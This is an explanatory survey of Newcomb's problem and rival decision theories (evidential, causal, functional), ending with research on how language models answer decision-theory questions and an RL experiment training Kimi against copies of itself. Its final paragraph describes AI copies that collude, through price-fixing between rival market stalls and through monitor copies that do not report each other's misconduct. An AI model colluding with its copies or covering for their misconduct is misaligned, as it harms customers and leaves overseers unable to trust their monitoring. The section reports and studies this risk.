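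Greene (2018), in *Success-First Decision Theories*, concludes that the wealth of evidentialists in the original problem does not vindicate their theory, because their success does not generalize. He thinks the riches objection is about which decision theory is more profitable to follow, rather than which act is more profitable. That standard favours one-boxing in both the original problem and the version with transparent boxes, as functional decision theory does. Some of the intuitive support for one-boxing may therefore not be support for evidential decision theory. Schwarz describes students who favoured one box because committing to it would make the million likely. Many came to agree that this reasoning also applies when the boxes are transparent.

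In *Riches and Rationality*, Gallow presents Ahmed's reply through Erica, a one-boxer arguing with a two-boxer called Chloe. Erica says that two people face the same choice only if they have the same options, evidence, probabilities and desires. Someone who sees a million has different evidence from someone who sees an empty box, so she thinks comparing their winnings proves nothing. In the original problem, one-boxers and two-boxers have the same evidence, so she thinks the comparison is fair. Her position is consistent, but it qualifies the simple view that rational agents win.

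EDT also gives odd advice to someone who may look inside the opaque box before choosing. She knows that if she looks, she will take both boxes whatever she sees. Wells calculates that, under EDT, she should pay up to $799,000 to avoid looking if the predictor is 90% reliable. Isaacs and Levinstein (2024), in *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich*, consider a $1 fee in a similar case. They think paying it is less foolish than it looks, because it prevents a later choice that she now expects to be worse. Evidentialists who pay a small fee still end up richer than causalists.

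In 2008, Frank Arntzenius tried to find a game in which evidentialists would foreseeably end up poorer. If he succeeded, the reasoning in step 5 would count against EDT as well. In his game, the Yankees win 90% of their games against the Red Sox. A bet on the Yankees wins $1 or loses $2, and a bet on the Red Sox wins $2 or loses $1. Before each bet, a perfect predictor tells the bettor whether she will win it. Either way, the Red Sox bet looks $1 better, so EDT always recommends it, and a bettor who follows EDT loses an average of 70 cents a game. According to Arntzenius, a causalist would keep betting on the Yankees and gain an average of 70 cents a game.

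Ahmed and Price object that the example is subtly incoherent and that it averages over the wrong population of bets. Wells accepts that the example fails. Among bettors who have heard that they will win, those who back the Red Sox make $2 and those who back the Yankees make $1. Red Sox backers also do better among bettors who have heard that they will lose. So EDT does not recommend the worse bet to anyone who has heard the announcement. It is also doubtful that the causalist profits. If she hears that she will lose and expects to back the Yankees, she should infer that the Yankees will lose, and CDT then recommends switching to the Red Sox.

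### Equal opportunity

Wells thinks one-boxers are richer because they more often get a chance at the million. Suppose an observer puts the million in the opaque box for people with blue eyes. A blue-eyed man who takes one box every month will become far richer than a green-eyed man who takes both. The blue-eyed man is rich because of his eye color, even though he gives up $1,000 each time by taking only one box. Now suppose that Newcomb's predictor scans people's brains for a property that is common among one-boxers. People with the property often get a chance at the million, and people without it rarely do. Wells therefore thinks that step 5 fails.

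The two cases differ slightly in what the chooser already knows. People know their eye colour, so EDT also recommends taking both boxes in the first game, whereas the chooser in Newcomb's problem learns about her brain partly by choosing. One-boxers can argue that this difference matters. But two-boxers now have a rival explanation of the wealth gap, and one-boxers can't answer it just by pointing to the gap again.

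Wells also wanted a game in which everyone has the same opportunities and evidentialists still end up poorer. A fair coin determines whether a box contains a $6,000 check or a $4,000 invoice. The player can take the box for free or pay $3,000 for it, which gets her nothing extra. A predictor has forecast whether she will pay, and it controls a light. It turns the light on if the box holds the check and it expects her not to pay, and off if the box holds the invoice and it expects her to pay. Otherwise it tosses a coin to set the light. She can look at the light before deciding, or pay a $2,000 fee to decide without looking.

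Assume that the predictor is never wrong. EDT then values the two acts like this:

| | Pay $3,000 for the box | Take it for free |
|---|---|---|
| Light on | Certain check: +$3,000 | Check with probability 2/3: +$2,667 |
| Light off | Check with probability 1/3: −$3,667 | Certain invoice: −$4,000 |

Under EDT, she would pay for a box she could take for free, whatever she sees. Since she can foresee this, she pays the $2,000 fee instead, takes the box for free, and loses an average of $1,000. A causalist looks at the light, takes the box for free, and gains an average of $1,000.

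Evidentialists would avoid the loss if they could bind themselves in advance to take the box for free. Wells replies that the causalists in his game cannot bind themselves either, and they still do better. Ahmed objected in 2020 that the players do not start in the same position, because each expects to follow her own theory later. But Weatherson has a good reply, which is that one-boxers and two-boxers also have different expectations, since one-boxers expect a full box and two-boxers an empty one. If such a difference makes Wells's comparison unfair, it makes the riches objection unfair too.

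Weatherson adds a game that avoids Ahmed's complaint. A player sees how a fair coin landed and announces "up" or "down". A demon that has predicted her strategy then guesses how the coin landed. After heads, "up" pays 40 if the demon guesses correctly and 400 if it does not, while "down" pays nothing, so everyone says "up". After tails, EDT recommends "down" because its expected payoff is 44, compared with 34 for "up". A player who follows this recommendation reveals the coin by her announcement, so the demon always guesses correctly and she averages 42. If she always says "up", the demon can only guess at random, and she averages 220 on heads and 34 on tails, or 127 overall. Gallow's version of CDT recommends always saying "up", though some other versions agree with EDT.

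Weatherson concludes that average wealth is a poor way to decide between EDT and CDT, not that EDT is false. If the 400 were less than 60, evidentialists would do better on average. But the two theories disagree only about what to say after tails, and the payoffs for that choice would not change.

### Repeated choices and fair comparisons

Ahmed's 2014 book, *Evidence, Decision and Causality*, defends one-boxing. *Why ain'cha rich?*, by Schwarz, reports that Ahmed accepts that taking both boxes is best given what is in them, but thinks this is irrelevant. He argues that if people faced Newcomb's problem repeatedly, those who considered what would happen if they acted otherwise would consistently do worse than those who ignored it. Ahmed regards this as overwhelming empirical evidence for one-boxing, and thinks causalists have only an intuition on their side.

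To get from many choices to one, the argument needs a principle about sequences, and Gallow's Erica proposes that whatever it is rational to choose once, it is rational to choose repeatedly, provided that the choice stays the same. Over a long series, average winnings almost certainly approach expected winnings, so repetition seems to remove the uncertainty. But the two sides disagree about when the choice stays the same. Ahmed holds the chooser's evidence fixed and lets the contents of the box vary. Schwarz holds fixed everything outside the chooser's control, including the contents, and in that series two-boxers make $1,000 more every time. Ahmed complains that nobody can justify preferring Schwarz's series without begging the question. Schwarz agrees, but he thinks the same is true of preferring Ahmed's series.

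Chloe adds that if choosing one box today does not influence later predictions, the predictor could make all its predictions before the first round. The money for the whole series would then be settled before she chose anything. The series is one large Newcomb problem, and each side will judge it as it judged the small one.

Adam Bales reached a similar conclusion in 2018. He proposed that comparing people's winnings is fair only if their circumstances are the same apart from their decisions and whatever those decisions make a difference to. Both sides could accept this but would apply it differently. One-boxers and two-boxers are comparable if making a difference means providing evidence, but not if it means causing something, because their boxes have different contents and their decisions didn't cause that difference. The riches objection therefore persuades only people who have already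 rejected the causal reading, which is a serious weakness in an argument meant to refute CDT.

### Wealth held and wealth created

Two-boxers are also playing for money, so they still need to explain how rationality relates to it. Chloe eventually proposes judging a choice by how much more or less money it brings than the alternative would have brought in the same circumstances. By this measure, two-boxing gains $1,000 and one-boxing loses $1,000. This is an objection to step 3, which credits the one-boxer's choice with all the money she takes home.

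Erica prefers to count how much each player's fortune rises. Chloe answers with a version like Joyce's, in which the predictor pays the million into the player's bank account the day before the choice. The one-boxer's fortune then does not rise when she refuses the $1,000, yet Erica and Chloe agree that nothing relevant has changed from the original problem.

Chloe's measure favors the less lucrative choice in a game with two envelopes. Envelope Y holds $20. Envelope X holds $100 if the predictor, which is 90% reliable, expected the player to take Y, and otherwise it is empty. People who take X average $10, and people who take Y get $20. But the first group would have averaged only $10 more with the other envelope, while the second group would have averaged $70 more. By her measure, Chloe should therefore take X, and she accepts that she will be poorer for it. A two-boxer can reasonably refuse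 to follow her, because taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem pays more than taking one whatever the predictor did, whereas someone who takes X should expect to find that Y would have paid more.

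## Precommitment and the design of AI agents

A causal decision theorist takes both boxes, but she would pay a lot to become a one-boxer before the prediction is made. Suppose that before the predictor examines her, someone offers her a pill that will make her take only the opaque box. Taking it changes what the predictor will find, and therefore what goes into that box. If the predictor is 99% reliable, she can expect $990,000 with the pill and $11,000 without it, so CDT recommends paying anything up to $979,000. Once the boxes are filled, the pill can only cost her $1,000, so CDT recommends refusing it. If she took it early and it wears off while she is standing in front of the boxes, she should take both and gain the extra $1,000.

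Derek Parfit called this "rational irrationality", because it is rational for her to make herself do something that will be irrational when she does it. David Gauthier disagreed, arguing that if it is rational to acquire a disposition, it is also rational to act on it.

Chappell's *Desirable Dispositions and Rational Actions* adapts a story that Parfit used against Gauthier. Tom always carries out his threats, even when doing so harms him, and everyone can see this. He straps on a bomb and threatens to blow up himself and his neighbour Joe unless Joe shines his shoes. Joe shines them, and later takes a pill that visibly makes him ignore all threats. Tom then leaves Joe alone until a mental glitch makes Tom threaten him again. Joe ignores the threat, and the bomb goes off.

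Gauthier could say that Joe accepted this risk when he took the pill, and that it was a good bet, but that only defends taking the pill. Ignoring threats was supposed to stop Tom from making any, and by then he had made one. Parfit's distinction seems right, and it allows a two-boxer to recommend the early pill and still call one-boxing a mistake. As Chappell points out, Joyce's Rachel would most like to have a one-boxer's disposition when the psychologist examines her and then take the $1,000 anyway.

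### Spohn's case for deciding early

Wolfgang Spohn defended two-boxing for decades before he changed his mind. In *Reversing 30 years of discussion* (Spohn 2012), he writes that the two-boxers' complaint that the problem rewards irrationality had come to sound self-pitying. He argues that CDT itself recommends one box if we distinguish a decision from the act that carries it out.

Spohn begins with Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle. A scientist offers you $10,000 if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink a toxin at noon tomorrow. The toxin will make you feel awful for a few hours. A brain scanner checks your intention, and you keep the money whether or not you drink. By noon you will have no reason to drink, and if you can foresee this, it is hard to see how you could form the intention. Spohn answers that being truly decided includes refusing to reconsider. Such a decision causes both the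 scanner's reading and the drinking, and $10,000 is worth a few hours of sickness. He concludes that you should decide before midnight to drink, and then drink at noon without reconsidering.

Spohn treats Newcomb's problem in the same way. To explain why the predictions match the choices, Eells supposed that a hidden common cause influences both, and he still recommended two boxes. Spohn proposes that the chooser's decision is the common cause. If it influenced the prediction, deciding on one box helped to put the million there, without any backward causation. He does not accept evidential reasoning in general. If a gene causes both cancer and the desire to smoke, he thinks a person with the desire should smoke. He would advise against smoking only if the desire itself caused the cancer.

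The obvious objection is that the chooser may first hear of the game when she is standing in front of the boxes, too late for her decision to influence the prediction. Spohn replies that she may have been committed to one box all along, just as people can believe that there are no polar bears in Africa without ever having considered the question. He concedes that this may be the weak part of his account. The weakness is serious because if she discovers that she is already committed, she has nothing left to decide, and if she discovers that she is not, the dominance argument applies to the decision she is about to make. Spohn's account gives causal theorists a good reason to be committed to one box before the prediction, but they already had a good reason to be.

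### An AI that can rewrite itself

A computer program may be able to change its own dispositions by editing its code. Yudkowsky argued in *Newcomb's Problem and Regret of Rationality* that an AI that two-boxes would rewrite itself to take one box if it considered in advance that it might face Newcomb's problem. If it expected problems of this kind without knowing their exact form, it would have to give itself a disposition that does well in them generally.

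CDT recommends that an AI make itself a one-boxer only for predictions it can still influence. Suppose that a program following CDT rewrites itself on Tuesday. One predictor copied its code on Monday, and another will copy it on Wednesday. The rewrite can affect only the second prediction, so by causal standards the best new code takes one box against Wednesday's predictor and two against Monday's, even if the predictors are equally reliable. If Monday's predictor can work out how the program will rewrite itself, it leaves the opaque box empty.

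### The twin prisoner's dilemma

Software is also easy to copy, and an agent's copies can raise the same problem as a predictor. In the twin prisoner's dilemma, two agents who reason in exactly the same way choose in separate rooms whether to cooperate or defect. Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, use these payoffs:

| | Twin cooperates | Twin defects |
|---|---|---|
| You cooperate | $1,000,000 each | You get $0, twin gets $1,001,000 |
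| You defect | You get $1,001,000, twin gets $0 | $1,000 each |

Lewis argued in his 1979 paper "Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem" that the two problems have the same structure. Defecting earns you $1,000 for certain, like taking the transparent box. You also get $1 million if and only if your twin cooperates, so the twin's choice corresponds to the prediction. Your twin need not choose before you do, as long as the twin's choice is good evidence of yours and neither choice causes the other.

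CDT recommends defecting, because you get $1,000 more whatever your twin does. Twins who follow it get $1,000 each. EDT recommends cooperating if the twins' choices match more than 50.05% of the time, the same threshold as in Newcomb's problem. Twins who follow that recommendation get $1,000,000 each.

Rewriting helps here too, but only if it happens early. If an AI following CDT expects someone to copy it and have the copies play this game, it has reason to rewrite itself to cooperate with them before the copying, since they will inherit the change. Once the copies are running, a copy that rewrites itself doesn't change the others, so it gives up $1,000 for nothing unless they can see its new code.

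### Functional decision theory

Yudkowsky and Soares want a theory that recommends cooperating and one-boxing without any earlier commitment. Their functional decision theory (FDT) treats a decision as the output of a mathematical function, which other people or machines may also be computing. The agent asks which output of that function would have the best results. MacAskill (2019), in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, writes P(S † A) for the probability that state S would obtain if the agent's algorithm were to output A. In the notation used for V and U above, the value of an act is then:

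Σ P(S † A) × u(A and S)

In the twin prisoner's dilemma, both players compute the same function. If it outputs "cooperate", each gets $1,000,000, and if it outputs "defect", each gets $1,000, so functional decision theory (FDT) recommends cooperating. Newcomb's predictor has an accurate model of the chooser's function, and the opaque box is likely to contain the million only if that function outputs "one box". FDT therefore recommends taking one box.

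Yudkowsky and Soares compare the chooser and the predictor to two calculators on opposite sides of the globe. If one shows 7336 as the sum of 6288 and 1048, the other almost certainly will too, although neither affects the other. Yudkowsky and Soares call this relation subjunctive dependence.

FDT and EDT agree so far, but they differ over the smoking lesion, a case in which a lesion causes both cancer and a love of smoking, but smoking is harmless. Smoking is worth $1,000 to the agent, and avoiding cancer is worth $1,000,000. In its simple form, EDT recommends not smoking, because smoking would be evidence of cancer. FDT recommends smoking, because the lesion does not compute or model the agent's decision, so the decision does not affect the probability of cancer. Yudkowsky and Soares support this distinction by imagining a CDT agent that can bind itself in advance in both Newcomb's problem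 and the smoking lesion. The agent would commit to taking one box, because doing so helps to bring about the million, but would not commit to avoiding smoking, because doing so does nothing to prevent cancer.

Levinstein and Soares argue in *Cheating Death in Damascus* that FDT also solves newer counterexamples to both CDT and EDT. In *FDT and the sacrificial volunteer's dilemma* (loops 2026), 1,000 identical programs, each with its own serial number, can each pay $1 to volunteer. If any program volunteers, every program that didn't gets $1 million. Programs that follow CDT or EDT all decline and get nothing. If FDT selects a policy for all the serial numbers at once, and the programs break ties in the same way, exactly one program volunteers. But a program that already knows it has the volunteer's serial number has no causal reason to adopt FDT.

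### Objections to functional decision theory

FDT sometimes recommends an act that the agent knows will be worse for her. MacAskill imagines two open boxes. Left contains a bomb that will burn the agent to death if she takes it, and Right is empty but costs $100 to take. A long-dead predictor, wrong only once in a trillion trillion times, put the bomb in Left if and only if it expected her to take Right. It left a note saying that it had put the bomb there. FDT recommends taking Left, because if her algorithm chose Left, the predictor would almost certainly have foreseen it and not put a bomb there.

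Defenders of FDT reply that we should judge the whole policy. People who would take Left save $100 in nearly every case and burn in one case in a trillion trillion, which is a good bet for anyone choosing a policy before the prediction. But the chooser here is in Joe's situation. She has already seen the bomb, so the savings in other cases don't help her.

Schwarz (2018), in *On Functional Decision Theory*, raises a similar objection about someone who can avoid ruin by paying a blackmailer $1. FDT recommends refusing because blackmailers tend to leave known refusers alone, but Schwarz answers that the victim is already being blackmailed. He admits that neither side can prove its judgement from neutral premises. He also disputes the claim that FDT's followers do better. They may face fewer blackmailers, but once blackmailed, they do worse than CDT's followers.

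In another of Schwarz's cases, a man knows that having children would make him miserable, but he would rather be miserable than not exist. His father probably faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended against having children, the man would probably not exist, so FDT recommends having them. He therefore has a worse life than a follower of CDT. A defender of FDT could reply that a family of CDT followers would have died out, which returns to the dispute about how to measure success.

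MacAskill also doubts that FDT recommends one box in most versions of Newcomb's problem. Suppose Scots tend to take one box and the English two, and the predictor looks only at nationality. The predictor is not running or modelling anyone's algorithm, so FDT seems to recommend two-boxing. Abram Demski, commenting on a draft, suggested that FDT's defenders could accept this. MacAskill thinks the theory would then lose much of its original appeal, since one-boxers did not seem to care how the predictor worked.

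He also argues that there is no fact about whether two physical systems run the same algorithm. He imagines a foreign calculator that puts a minus sign before every positive answer and omits it from every negative one. Whether it performs ordinary addition depends on what the sign means in that country. One reply is that reversing the signs converts this calculator's answers into an ordinary calculator's, and vice versa, and that an agent can use such a correspondence whenever she can find and test it. This is sensible advice for someone facing an actual copy of herself, but it leaves her with CDT where she can find no correspondence, so it is a more modest theory than the original.

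The most fundamental objection is that FDT requires the agent to reason from a mathematical impossibility. If a function outputs "one box" for a given input, it cannot output "both" for that input, yet the agent must consider what would happen if it did. Schwarz points out that in ordinary mathematics anything follows from a false supposition, including that the box contains a round square. Kocurek, in *Counterpossibles, Functional Decision Theory, and Artificial Agents*, notes that FDT's own proponents admit they lack a satisfactory account of such suppositions.

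Yudkowsky and Soares regard this as an open problem. Jessica Taylor (2026), in *A cat-belling problem for FDT*, argues that it has no solution. FDT needs counterfactuals about what would be true if a program returned something other than what it actually returns, but a mathematical theory strong enough to prove what programs return will refute the antecedent of any such counterfactual. Taylor concludes that these counterfactuals do not exist and that nobody can therefore adequately formalize FDT. She aims her argument only at the 2017 proposal, not at every related theory.

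Some researchers have built toy models in which an agent considers what it can prove would follow from each possible output. Others have the agent assign probabilities to mathematical statements it has not yet proved or refuted. These methods show that a program can reason sensibly before it knows its own output, but they do not give a general account of what would have happened if that output had been different. Until someone gives one, FDT is well defined only in cases simple enough for people to agree on the answer, such as an exact twin.

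Schwarz would rather change what the agent wants. If you care about your twin's money as much as your own, cooperating is better whatever your twin does. It raises the joint total from $1,001,000 to $2,000,000 if the twin cooperates, and from $2,000 to $1,001,000 if the twin defects. CDT then recommends cooperating without any impossible suppositions. Such an agent would still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, but Schwarz thinks that situation practically never arises. This defence is weaker for software, because people can copy and test it before they use it.

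### What language models say

Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, built the benchmark DTBench to study how language models reason about these problems. According to Epoch AI, it contains 407 capability questions, which have objectively correct answers, and 130 attitude questions, such as whether to take one box. A capability question might ask what CDT recommends in a new case, and a model can answer it correctly without accepting CDT. Random guessing would get 40% of the capability questions right. *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 got 98%.

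Oesterheld and colleagues found in 2024 that more capable models were more likely to favour one-boxing. The pattern still held in 2026. Across all the models tested, capability scores on DTBench had a correlation of about 0.8 with rejecting CDT's answers to the attitude questions. The correlation was 0.97 among Anthropic's models but only 0.55 among OpenAI's. This may mean that better reasoning leads models away from CDT, but newer models may also have learned from more text by people who favour one-boxing.

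These results also do not show that the models accept EDT, since EDT and FDT agree on most of DTBench. *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner's dilemmas* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol each preferred FDT in all 100 of its answers.

*Every Major LLM is a 1-Box Smoking Thirder*, an informal test from early 2026, found that seven leading models all favoured one box. Six of them also favoured smoking in the lesion problem, a combination that fits FDT better than simple EDT, and the seventh declined to answer. When the tester reduced the million to $1,001, only DeepSeek and Kimi switched to two boxes. With a 99% reliable predictor, one box is then worth $990.99 and two are worth $1,010.01, so both EDT and FDT recommend switching, although the post suggests that the models that switched were not reasoning from principle. Grok worked out nearly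 the same figures and still chose one box, which looks more like habit than an application of either theory.

### Training against copies

The August 2026 experiment on Kimi K2.6, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, tested whether training could change such attitudes. The researchers used reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to repeat behaviour that earns a high score. Kimi played prisoner's dilemmas against copies of itself. If both players cooperated, each got 1 point, and if both defected, each got 0. If only one defected, it got 2 points and the other lost 1.

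For each prompt, the researchers sampled 16 answers and scored each by its average result against the other 15. They then reinforced answers that scored above the group's average and discouraged those below it. If eight answers cooperate and eight defect, a cooperator meets seven cooperators and eight defectors, and averages −0.07 points. A defector meets eight cooperators and seven defectors, and averages 1.07. The group's average is 0.5, so training makes defection more likely. Training keeps favoring defection even though a group of defectors scores 0 and a group of cooperators would score 1, because the method compares answers only within a group. It scores each answer with the others held fixed, much as CDT holds the twin's choice fixed.

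After 70 training steps, Kimi was 3.4 times as likely to name CDT as the correct decision theory. On DTBench's attitude questions, 24 answers moved from agreeing only with EDT to agreeing only with CDT, and two moved the other way. Kimi agreed that cooperating in a twin prisoner's dilemma is irrational in none of 20 attempts before training and in 18 afterwards. Yet when the researchers asked whether LessWrong recommends irrational behaviour in that dilemma, Kimi still answered no all 20 times, so its new opinion depended heavily on the wording.

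The researchers designed a very simple setting to make the effect easy to observe, and they think developers are very unlikely to train commercial models on games that mirror the twin prisoner's dilemma so directly. In more varied training with several agents, the pressure towards CDT may be weaker and noisier, though there may also be far more of that training. Other training might easily override the effect. Still, the experiment shows that rewarding a model's actions can change its stated philosophy. It is less clear whether changing a model's stated philosophy would change its actions. A model that endorses FDT in conversation might still defect in a task that does not look like a philosophy problem.

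Redwood's researchers worry that AI systems following CDT would miss opportunities for mutually beneficial cooperation. But cooperation between copies of an AI system can be bad for everyone else. In one of Kimi's training games, two copies run rival market stalls and choose whether to hold their prices or slash them. Holding prices counts as cooperation, but it amounts to price-fixing for the customers. Copies that monitor each other for misconduct might also cooperate by not reporting it. Training them to follow CDT would not reliably prevent this, because copies that want the same outcome can have causal reasons to collude, just as Schwarz's unselfish twins have causal reasons to cooperate.
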